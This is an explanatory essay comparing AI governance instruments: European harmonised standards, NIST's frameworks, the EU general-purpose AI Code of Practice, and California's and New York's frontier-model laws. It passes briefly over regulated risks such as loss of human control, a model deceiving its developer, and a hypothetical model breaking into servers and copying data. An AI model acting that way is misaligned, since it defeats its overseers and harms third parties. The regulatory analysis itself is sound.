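EN 18286, the quality management standard, mainly covers Article 17. The Commission also wanted it to cover much of Article 11, on technical documentation, for which no separate standard was requested. The technical detail on risk, data, logging, oversight and accuracy belongs in the other standards. So the ranking company could follow EN 18286 fully and rely on it for its procedures, but would still have to show by other means that its data are suitable and its rankings accurate.

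Certifiers will want to sell certificates of compliance with the standard. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) calls certification "one potential avenue" to the presumption of conformity. For AI in products such as medical devices, BSI's own outline of the assessment also includes a review of the technical documentation and verification of models and datasets.

It is also legally unclear whether citation of EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The Commission's request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 and lists Article 17 only among the further requirements that the standards should specify. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, wrote before the standard's adoption that citation would "hopefully" bring a presumption for Article 17. By citing EN 18286, the Commission has indicated that it considers the standard adequate. Courts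 are unlikely to examine the legal effect of that citation before the duties apply in December 2027.

### How the draft on risk management works

prEN 18228, the draft that implements Article 9, follows the tradition of product safety. The version that went to enquiry in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It excludes risks to the organisation itself, so the ranking company cannot count a possible lawsuit as the harm to prevent. The steps below follow the draft's contents and definitions, but the details about the software are invented.

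To prepare, top management adopts a policy for setting criteria for acceptable risk. The company draws up separate criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk. It makes sure its staff are competent, writes a risk management plan and opens a file for the records.

**Purpose and misuse.** The company must describe the software's intended purpose. Its sales materials count towards that definition as well as its instructions, so it cannot define the purpose as narrowly as it likes. If a brochure promises that recruiters will "never read a bad application again", the company will have trouble arguing that it expected recruiters to read every application. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, whether deliberate or not, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score.

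A hazard is a potential source of harm, which here might be a set of past hiring decisions in which managers rarely chose people with career breaks. In one scenario, the model learns the pattern and a hurried recruiter looks only at the first 20 names. The hazardous situation arises when somebody returning from parental leave applies. The harm is interference with that person's right not to suffer discrimination. Under the draft, interference with a right requires no actual detriment, so it counts as harm even if the applicant never finds out or soon gets a better job.

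The company estimates the probability of the harm and its severity. Probability includes how many people are exposed and whether they can avoid the harm. If 40,000 people a year apply through the software, one in 20 has a career break and the software wrongly drops a tenth of those with a break from the shortlist, about 200 people a year are harmed. Severity need not be a number. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, which took its risk vocabulary from an earlier version of prEN 18228, lists what to consider when a harm affects people's rights, including how many people it affects, whether anyone can put it right and whether it affects children.

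**Evaluation.** The company compares each estimate with its criteria. Any unacceptable risk has to come down before the software goes on sale.

The company writes a test plan, carries out the tests and reports the results. Under Article 9, it must set its metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing, so it can't choose a pass mark after seeing the scores. It may also test the software in real-world conditions, for instance with a few employers, and participants may have to give informed consent.

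**Control.** VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, sets out the hierarchy of controls. Inherently safe design comes first, protective measures second, and information and training for users last. The ranking company might first retrain the model without employment dates. It might then add a warning that appears when one group's shortlisting rate falls too far. Only after that would it turn to the manual. Companies can be tempted to work in the opposite order, since a paragraph in the manual costs less than a new model. (VDE finds no such ranking in Article 9. The article does list the same types of measure in the same order, however, and reserves the second for risks that the provider cannot eliminate.)

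The company then verifies that the measures work, evaluates the residual risk for each hazard and checks that it has dealt with all of them.

Several small risks can add up to a large one. The software might rank older applicants, people with career breaks and people with foreign degrees each slightly too low. Even if each of these effects is within its own limit, a 58-year-old engineer who qualified in Ukraine and took two years off might have almost no chance. The company therefore judges the overall residual risk, meaning all the remaining risks together. If the total is acceptable, the company describes the residual risks in the instructions for use. VDE concludes that if the total is not acceptable, the company may not put the system on the market.

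The company reviews the whole process before launch. After launch, it collects, examines and acts on information from customers, complaints and especially the system's logs. If it finds a new hazard, it returns to the analysis.

The draft's requirements are more specific than those of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it prescribes an order for the controls and a separate decision on the overall risk. But it resembles the international standard in one crucial respect, because it "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

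### The rest of the set

EN 18286 and prEN 18228 belong to a set of standards that the Commission wants to work as a single system, covering all of Articles 9 to 15 and 17, as well as conformity assessment under Article 43. Nannini and colleagues map the drafts, as they stood in January 2026, to the Act. The table adds what has happened since.

| Articles of the AI Act | Subject | Document | Latest known status |
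|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026; comment period in Germany ended 11 November |
| 10 | Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Working draft in early 2026 |
| 10 | Bias | prEN 18283 | Working draft in early 2026 |
| 12 | Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026 |
| 13 and 14 | Transparency and human oversight | Other parts of prEN 18229 | Drafts in July 2026 |
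| 15 | Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 in the January 2026 numbering | Working draft in early 2026 |
| 15 | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026 |
| 17 | Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| 43 | Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft in July 2026 |

The drafts are not yet fully consistent. In January, one document covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By the end of May it covered only logging, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists it under its new title. The draft on risk management, which had gone to enquiry three weeks earlier, still refers to it by the old title. The committee can easily correct this, but until it does, a company could not be sure which clauses on transparency and oversight it had to apply as part of its risk management.

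Several of these standards will matter to the ranking company, probably most of all the one on bias, since past hiring decisions are a poor guide to who would have done the job well. For the standard on accuracy, the Commission defines "accuracy" as the system's ability to perform the task for which its provider designed it, and statistical accuracy is only one possible measure of that. Where justified, the Commission also wants metrics and "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of AI system.

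The cybersecurity draft covers organisational and technical measures over the whole life of a high-risk system, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* page. These measures include protection against attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI, for instance by adding manipulated examples to the training data.

The conformity assessment standard has to work both for companies that check themselves and for outside assessors. Its drafters can build on a 2024 technical report, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* page describes. The report compares existing kinds of assessment, such as inspection and certification, with the Act's requirements and identifies the gaps.

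CEN and CENELEC aimed to complete the set by the end of 2026, using a shortened procedure for the six most delayed drafts. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date for prEN 18228. That is a month after the Commission's request expires, so either the standard will have to be published earlier or the request will have to be extended.

### Common specifications as a fallback

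A regulator that commissions standards from another body needs a fallback if they never arrive. Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if CEN and CENELEC have refused its request, missed the deadline, delivered standards that do not meet the request, or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. The Commission may do this only if the Official Journal contains no reference to a suitable harmonised standard and the Commission does not expect to publish such a reference within a reasonable period.

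A company that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A company that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so common specifications are somewhat less voluntary than harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard, it must repeal the common specifications that cover the same requirements.

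The Commission already has grounds to consider this option, because CEN and CENELEC had none of the requested standards ready on 31 August 2025. Even EN 18286 did not enter public enquiry until two months later. Whether the Commission may step in on the remaining subjects therefore depends mainly on how soon it expects to cite a standard.

Supporters regard Article 41 as a safeguard because the standards bodies know they cannot block the law by failing to agree. But to write common specifications itself, the Commission would need the technical expertise for which it turned to those bodies. Common specifications are more credible as a threat, or as a way to cover one missing subject, than as a replacement for the full set of standards.

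### Who decides how much risk is too much

The most obvious objection to the draft of prEN 18228 concerns its sentence about acceptable risk levels. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the ranking company could lower its shortlisting criterion from 80 per cent to 60 and still follow every step. But under a cited version of prEN 18228, it would gain a legal presumption of conformity rather than just a certificate, even though that presumption would rest partly on a limit the company had chosen itself.

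The draft defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society". A software company has no special insight into those values, and it has a financial interest in concluding that they permit more risk. For physical safety, it can at least consult accident statistics and earlier products. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded standardisation project, notes that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but that methods for fundamental rights are lacking.

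A strict rule in the law would not necessarily have been better. The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce residual risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) considered this unworkable, particularly if regulators interpreted it narrowly, because it would neither keep the burden proportionate nor make AI more trustworthy. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits, and made the value judgements involved more explicit. The final Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", initially by the provider.

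Defenders of the draft can point to the risk management standard for medical devices, EN ISO 14971, which has almost the same sentence (iTeh Standards, *Medical devices*, 2019). It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria but specifies no acceptable levels of risk. Makers of pacemakers and thermometers both use the standard, and no single limit would suit both. Bisconti and Galisai's argument against one pass mark for all AI systems applies to medical devices too.

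The company's freedom also has limits. It must set its criteria through a documented process, take account of the state of the art and keep the records in a file that an authority can inspect. The draft devotes one annex to fundamental rights and another to the evidence behind the criteria. It distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows to be limited to some extent. A company cannot declare an interference acceptable if the law forbids it. Because the presumption is rebuttable, an authority that finds unlawful discrimination can act regardless of the limit the company recorded.

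These replies are persuasive for health and safety but less so for rights. For all but the simplest medical devices, an independent body normally reviews the manufacturer's work and can compare the criteria with years of clinical experience. The ranking company assesses its own work, and an authority may not examine its file until somebody complains. An applicant who never learns why the software ranked them low is unlikely to complain.

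Standards for particular uses could narrow the gap, for example by setting the same limits for all providers of hiring software. The Commission's request expressly allows specifications for individual sectors and types of system, but all the standards in the table are general.

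## The case for voluntary government frameworks and better measurement first

A numerical limit for hiring software would be of little use unless two testers examining the same product got roughly the same result. For many kinds of AI, nobody can promise that yet. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework acknowledges a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". Supporters of NIST's approach conclude that detailed binding rules are premature. They want the government to bring experts together, improve the measurements and propose drafts. Private-sector bodies would then write the standards, and legislators could refer to them later.

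### Why AI is hard to measure

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, describes why AI systems are hard to test. Engineers usually test a complex product by checking the parts separately and then together. This works badly for many AI systems, because it is hard to predict how a model will affect the software built around it. The knowledge needed for testing is also divided, for example between the developer that understands a language model and the bank that knows the customers who will be asking it questions.

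Test results often show only how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, and they go out of date when the system or its surroundings change. It is also easy to measure the wrong thing. For example, a company that tests the security of its model but ignores the servers the model runs on has not measured the security of its system. According to the outline, tests may never fully settle some heavily debated ethical questions.

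NIST wants the standard to help organisations design their own tests rather than prescribe methods, because "the field is developing too rapidly". TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, welcomed this choice. Its members include leading AI developers, who would have to use any methods that became compulsory, so their support is weak evidence that NIST is right.

However, the outline describes supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as relatively mature, with well-established ways to test it. Immature measurement is therefore a much better reason to delay detailed rules for chatbots than for supervised models such as those that predict from past loans whether a borrower will repay.

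### One risk through the four functions

Congress called for the AI Risk Management Framework in a 2020 law, and NIST published it in January 2023. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and suitable for organisations of any size in any sector. It lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as reliability, safety, privacy and fairness. These can conflict, and arc42's *NIST AI RMF* page notes that the framework does not rank them.

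The practical part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Each contains more specific outcomes and actions, which "do not constitute a checklist", according to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). An online Playbook suggests ways to achieve the outcomes.

Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards and guidelines group, gives the example of a bank applying the framework to the facial recognition it uses to sign up customers. The details that follow are invented. Suppose the bank's app compares a selfie with the photo on an identity card. One risk is that the app rejects genuine customers, particularly older ones whose photos are out of date.

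The Govern function covers the whole organisation and is ongoing. The bank decides who is accountable for AI risks, trains its staff and sets rules for buying AI from other companies. It makes the head of retail banking responsible for the app.

Under the map function, the bank works out what the app is for, who it affects and what could go wrong. Staff realise that a customer the app rejects may live an hour from the nearest branch. They also note that the matching algorithm comes from a supplier, so the bank cannot inspect it fully.

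The bank then has to measure the risk. The *Measure* page of NIST's Playbook recommends starting with the most significant risks and documenting any that the organisation will not or cannot measure. In a trial with volunteers, the app wrongly rejects 1 per cent of people under 70 and 4 per cent of older people. If 10,000 people over 70 apply each year, about 400 will be wrongly rejected. The bank has no good way to count people who give up before taking a selfie, so it records that gap.

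Under Manage, the bank decides what to do. Accepting looser matches would let more impostors through, so it instead offers rejected applicants a video call with an employee. It also checks the figures every quarter.

Face recognition is an unusually easy case, since NIST has tested these algorithms for more than two decades. If the bank wanted to know how often a chatbot gives harmful financial advice, it would first have to decide what counts as harmful and which of many possible questions to ask.

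Like ISO/IEC 42001 and the European draft on risk management, the framework does not specify whether 4 per cent is too many. But under the framework, the bank gains neither a certificate nor a presumption of conformity by choosing a lenient limit.

### The second edition

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for public comment. It succeeds version 1.0, and NIST's diagram of it shows the same four functions. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is titled *Super intelligence*. The new name therefore does not in itself limit the framework to the most powerful systems.

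The revision follows a July 2025 instruction from the White House, which told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This is a weakness of agency frameworks, because the White House can have a topic removed by instructing NIST, while a government that wanted the same change to an ISO standard would need the votes of other countries' standards bodies.

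### Zero Drafts

NIST began its Zero Drafts pilot in March 2025 because people wanted AI standards sooner and wanted a wider range of experts to help write them. These aims conflict, because a larger group usually takes longer to agree, so NIST collects the wider input before the formal process starts.

NIST first proposes topics and asks which ones matter most. For each topic it selects, it publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it after further comments. It then submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard. Anyone can comment by email, without joining a national standards body.

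As Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, NIST took up two of the four topics it first offered. The table shows how far each had progressed by 30 July 2026.

| Topic | Progress |
|---|---|
| Public documentation of AI models and datasets | Outline, then a full draft in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September |
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Outline in July 2025 |
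| Concepts and terms for the parts of AI systems and the people involved | Not taken up |
| Technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks | Not taken up |

NIST had not submitted a zero draft by then, so no standards body had accepted one. The documentation draft, which includes templates, may need only one more revision. It reached that stage 16 months after the pilot began.

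The TEVV draft will go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI agrees to propose it, SC 42 will hold its usual ballot on new projects. A thorough draft could help in that ballot by showing members what they are being asked to support. From then on, NIST expects to have no more influence than any typical contributor. The pilot gives people outside the standards bodies a say in the first draft, but they have no vote on the final text, and the committee may remove points they persuaded NIST to include.

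### TEVV-Athlon

The TEVV outline separates four terms that people in AI often confuse. Evaluation is the broadest and means finding out how well something meets a set of criteria. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Testing is one method of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure. If the bank's contract allowed the app to reject up to 5 per cent of genuine customers and it rejected 4 per cent, it would pass verification. It could still fail validation if it rejected too many older customers, because the bank needs them to be able to open accounts.

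While work on the zero draft continued, NIST published its own method for designing an evaluation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), which was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October. A system goes through several Events, as in a decathlon. The Events and Tools together produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

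Marks (2026) names the four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The following invented example applies them to an employer thinking of buying the applicant-ranking software.

1. **Articulate and organise.** The employer states what it needs to know, which is whether the software saves recruiters time without hiding good applicants who have had career breaks.
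2. **Define and construct.** It chooses two Blocks: the effect of a career break on an applicant's rank, and how much recruiters rely on the ranking. For the first, the software will rank 200 pairs of applications that are identical except for a career break. For the second, ten recruiters will use the software for a month. The Tools are the software's logs and a short questionnaire.
3. **Apply and measure.** A career break costs an applicant four places on average. The logs show that recruiters rarely open an application below 20th place.
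4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** Four places sounds trivial among 300 applicants. But an applicant who would have been 18th drops to 22nd, and probably nobody reads the application. The employer also asks what it has not tested, such as the effect of a foreign degree.

Neither event alone would have revealed the problem. A standard test of ranking accuracy might also have missed it, because the harm depends on how recruiters behave.

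Marks, a risk consultant, approves of not having a fixed list of tests. He has seen organisations become good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. The draft also warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A developer can train a model to do well on a known benchmark without making it more useful.

This flexibility makes results hard to compare. Two employers who design different Events for the same software may reach different conclusions, and the supplier cannot show one result to all its customers. This would eliminate much of the saving that supporters of international standards promise.

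In other projects, NIST is working on shared methods that could make results comparable. Early in 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* concedes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sought comments on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much more people can do with a model's help than without it.

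NIST also runs tests itself. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that a programme launched in July grades models on exclusive data. If developers have never seen the questions, a model cannot score well by memorising the answers. The programme is still small: it started with three tests and results from one model, according to NIST's road map, which plans four phases of development.

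### AI agents

Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as sending emails or moving money, with little supervision. In February 2026, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. An April presentation by NIST (2026) lists related work on measuring agents, adapting existing cybersecurity guidance and taking part in American and international standards projects.

As part of this work, NIST is exploring ways to check an agent's identity and authorisation, and it wants to offer practical guidelines. If an agent asks a bank to transfer €5,000, the bank needs to know whose agent it is, whether the customer allowed it to make payments, and up to what amount. The presentation describes work under way, not a finished standard for agents.

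It is also unclear who should act when an AI system causes harm. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that future work includes updating the agency's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### A framework that nobody can fail

US law limits how much energy a refrigerator of a given size can use, and any refrigerator that exceeds its limit fails. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) contrasts this with proposals for AI risk management, including NIST's, which mainly call for organisations to follow and document certain processes. A bank could find that its app rejects 4 per cent of older customers, record the figure, do nothing and still claim to use NIST's framework.

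Critics of NIST's approach can point to refrigerators as a product with a clear limit on energy use, but its supporters can reply that a limit in kilowatt-hours requires an agreed way to measure it. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* notes that the system of limits, labels and tests took decades to reach its present state.

It is hard to say how many organisations follow the framework, because NIST issues no certificates for it and companies need not report using it. There is therefore no equivalent of the ISO Survey. The 240 contributing organisations were interested in the text, but some may never have applied it. Use is probably uneven, because companies that expect bad results have the least reason to look for them.

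*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, objects to AI companies deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would give NIST and other agencies six months to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each level. The system would be based on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

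This proposal challenges the idea that measurement has to come first. Officials can use expert judgement to assign a pathogen to a biosafety level without calculating the exact probability that it will escape. Defenders of NIST's approach can answer that a pathogen is much the same in every laboratory, whereas the harm from an AI system depends on who uses it and for what. That answer is good for hiring software but weaker for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the main danger then is the model's capabilities.

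Voluntary frameworks can also be secret, and when they are, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone follows them. The White House finalised a framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. NIST, by contrast, publishes its drafts and invites comments.

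The main reply to these critics is that a voluntary text can gain force later. When the AI Risk Management Framework came out, the law firm Akin expected it to help determine whether a company's use of AI was reasonable, even though no law required anyone to follow it. Another firm, Crowell & Moring (2026), thought NIST's draft guidelines on AI and cybersecurity could similarly become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs.

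Texas went further in its 2025 AI law, which offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on applying the framework to generative AI or with another recognised framework. A court may have to decide what substantial compliance means for guidance that NIST did not write as a checklist. The law also refers to the most recent version of the guidance, so NIST can change what a company has to show by revising it.

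Contracts can be more precise. The bank could require its supplier to follow the framework and to keep wrongful rejections below 2 per cent in every age group. The supplier could then fail to meet that limit, whereas the framework alone sets none. A large bank can insist on such a clause, but a small credit union that buys the same software probably has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

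## The case for codes of practice for the most advanced models

Developers keep releasing more capable models whether or not anyone has agreed how to measure risks such as how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. For the most advanced models, some regulators, researchers and developers favour codes of practice, which regulators organise and developers help to write.

One reason to use codes of practice for the most advanced models is that they can be written faster than international standards. An international standard can take more than three years, and a leading developer may release several models in a single year. The other reason is that developers have much of the relevant knowledge. For instance, outside experts cannot test a version of a model without its safeguards unless the developer provides it.

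The European Commission chose a code of practice for general-purpose models. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks, and its findings mention the "rapidly evolving" frontier and the wish to "leverage industry expertise". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code, and most leading Western developers signed it. The developers may support it simply because they prefer rules they helped to shape. Bengio's support is harder to explain that way, since he has warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI for years.

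### The EU's code and its legal effect

The AI Act places duties on all providers of general-purpose models and heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The Commission appointed independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking to draft the Code of Practice. They had nine months, according to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law. They published successive drafts and revised them after comments. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited feedback through an online survey and workshops for model providers, among other channels. Developers could thus meet separately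 with the drafters, but there was no vote on the text like the one national bodies hold on a standard.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting models, and the safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

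A signatory gets less legal protection than a company that follows a cited harmonised standard, because the Code brings no presumption of conformity. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the Code the "default and straightforward" way to demonstrate compliance, but the Code's own safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can accept that a developer followed the whole Code and still find a breach of the Act.

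Providers may also comply in other ways, but in practice the Code has some influence even on those that refuse to sign. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way.

### From a list of risks to a decision on release

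Suppose a developer is about to release a model that answers virology questions much better than its predecessor. The steps below follow the safety chapter, but the developer and its figures are invented.

The developer first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. In the framework, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

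When identifying a model's risks, the developer must always include four: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or democratic processes. The developer writes scenarios for each risk, including one in which a person with a biology degree but no laboratory experience uses the model to work through the steps of producing a virus.

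To analyse a risk, the developer first gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as published research and records of past incidents. It then runs tests on the model, which must include open-ended exploration as well as fixed questions. For the biological risk, it might run a trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. They complete 20 per cent of the steps with only a search engine and 33 per cent with the model. The developer uses such results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, but a word such as "moderate" is enough.

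**Judgement.** The framework must contain measurable risk tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The model's score of 33 per cent is below the next tier, which this developer has set at 40, but the developer must apply a safety margin because its testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do and users may find better ways to prompt it. If the margin is ten points, the model counts as having reached the tier. The developer may not release it until it has put that tier's safeguards in place, such as filters on questions about dangerous viruses, and repeated the assessment.

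By the time a model is released, its developer has normally given the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning no longer hold. The report includes the results of the relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that officials see more than the examples the developer picked. The developer usually has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

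The Code specifies neither the 40 per cent nor the ten points. It leaves the company to decide how much risk is too much, as do ISO/IEC 42001 and the European draft on risk management. The Code is much more specific about other things. For example, a developer must protect its model from outside attackers, whom the Code defines as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack.

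The Code was also written to stay up to date. Unlike the Commission's request for harmonised standards, it uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. Best practice means whatever providers of these models accept as best at the time. When testing methods improve, the duty to use state-of-the-art methods becomes more demanding without an amendment. The drawback is that a developer cannot look up what the duty currently requires.

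### Commitment 8: precise offices, open standards

The eighth of the safety chapter's ten commitments covers who in the company manages systemic risk, and it shows how the drafters combined exact and open wording.

Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities: overseeing how the company handles risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that the processes work. The company divides these among its board, executives, operational teams and any auditors "as suitable" for its structure. The measure describes one arrangement that is sufficient. A board committee oversees how the company handles risk. Executives who run research or products own the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they manage those risks and must not also be in charge of research or products. A head of internal audit or someone similar reports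 to the board on whether the processes are adequate.

Under this arrangement, a head of research clearly cannot also be the chief risk officer. It is less clear whether the chief risk officer may report to the head of research, who could then set the officer's pay. Measure 8.1 does not mention reporting lines, and Measure 8.3, on risk culture, lists "sufficient independence" of staff only as one example of a healthy culture. Measure 8.2 requires "appropriate" people, money, information and computing power, but gives no amounts.

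In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment. According to its abstract, Measure 8.1 has the greatest need for clarification, and the report provides a detailed checklist for it. So the most detailed of the three measures was also the one that most needed a guide, little more than a year after the Code was published. This is partly because a precise rule about offices raises precise questions that nobody would ask about "appropriate" resources. The Commission can answer them with a checklist sooner than a new edition of a standard could be issued, but national standards bodies would at least have voted on the new edition.

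### California and New York

The leading developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 has made this compulsory for "large frontier developers" since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027.

Such a company must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical frameworks, but their wording differs slightly. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each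 topic, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York may therefore be able to reject a vague framework that would pass in California.

| | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
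| Revenue threshold for full duties | None, with simpler duties for smaller firms | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Harm that counts | Large-scale harm, with no fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
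| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The reporting times are comparable only if the same events count as incidents under each set of rules. Suppose a model breaks into another company's servers and copies data, and nobody is hurt. The Code requires developers to report a serious cyberattack within five days. In California and New York, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because both states' laws cover only incidents that involve death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's strict 72-hour deadline therefore applies only to a narrow range of events.

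### How SB 53 uses standards

The first topic on SB 53's list is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law requires only a description of this approach, although the California Governor's Office (2025) summarised it as describing how the company "has incorporated" them, which implies that it has done so. A developer could explain that it uses the risk process from ISO/IEC 42001 but its own tests for biological weapons, because the standard has none. Once a developer puts a standard into its framework, however, it must follow that part like the rest, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not.

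Standards also help keep the law's definition of a frontier model current. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change that definition, taking into account thresholds in international standards.

Critics consider this too slow. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an American advocacy group, argues that the law is hard to update and that federal agencies should be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. ARI would base these standards partly on the best practices that emerge from developers' own commitments, so it accepts that developers' experience should come first.

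SB 53's sponsors made the bill less strict to meet opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They dropped independent audits, which Illinois has since made compulsory from 2028, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, but the amended act contains no such ban. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. These cases weaken the claim that developers take part in rule-making mainly to contribute technical knowledge, since no technical discovery explains the higher revenue threshold.

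### Shared practices and formal standards

SB 53 does not define "industry-consensus best practices". The obvious place to look for them is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which Amazon and Meta later joined. Its staff and members write reports on subjects such as capability thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments. This work lets companies compare methods they might not describe to a committee of several dozen countries. But the Forum's members are developers, and consumer groups and foreign governments have no vote. The members might all agree on a practice because it is good, or only because none of them finds it too expensive.

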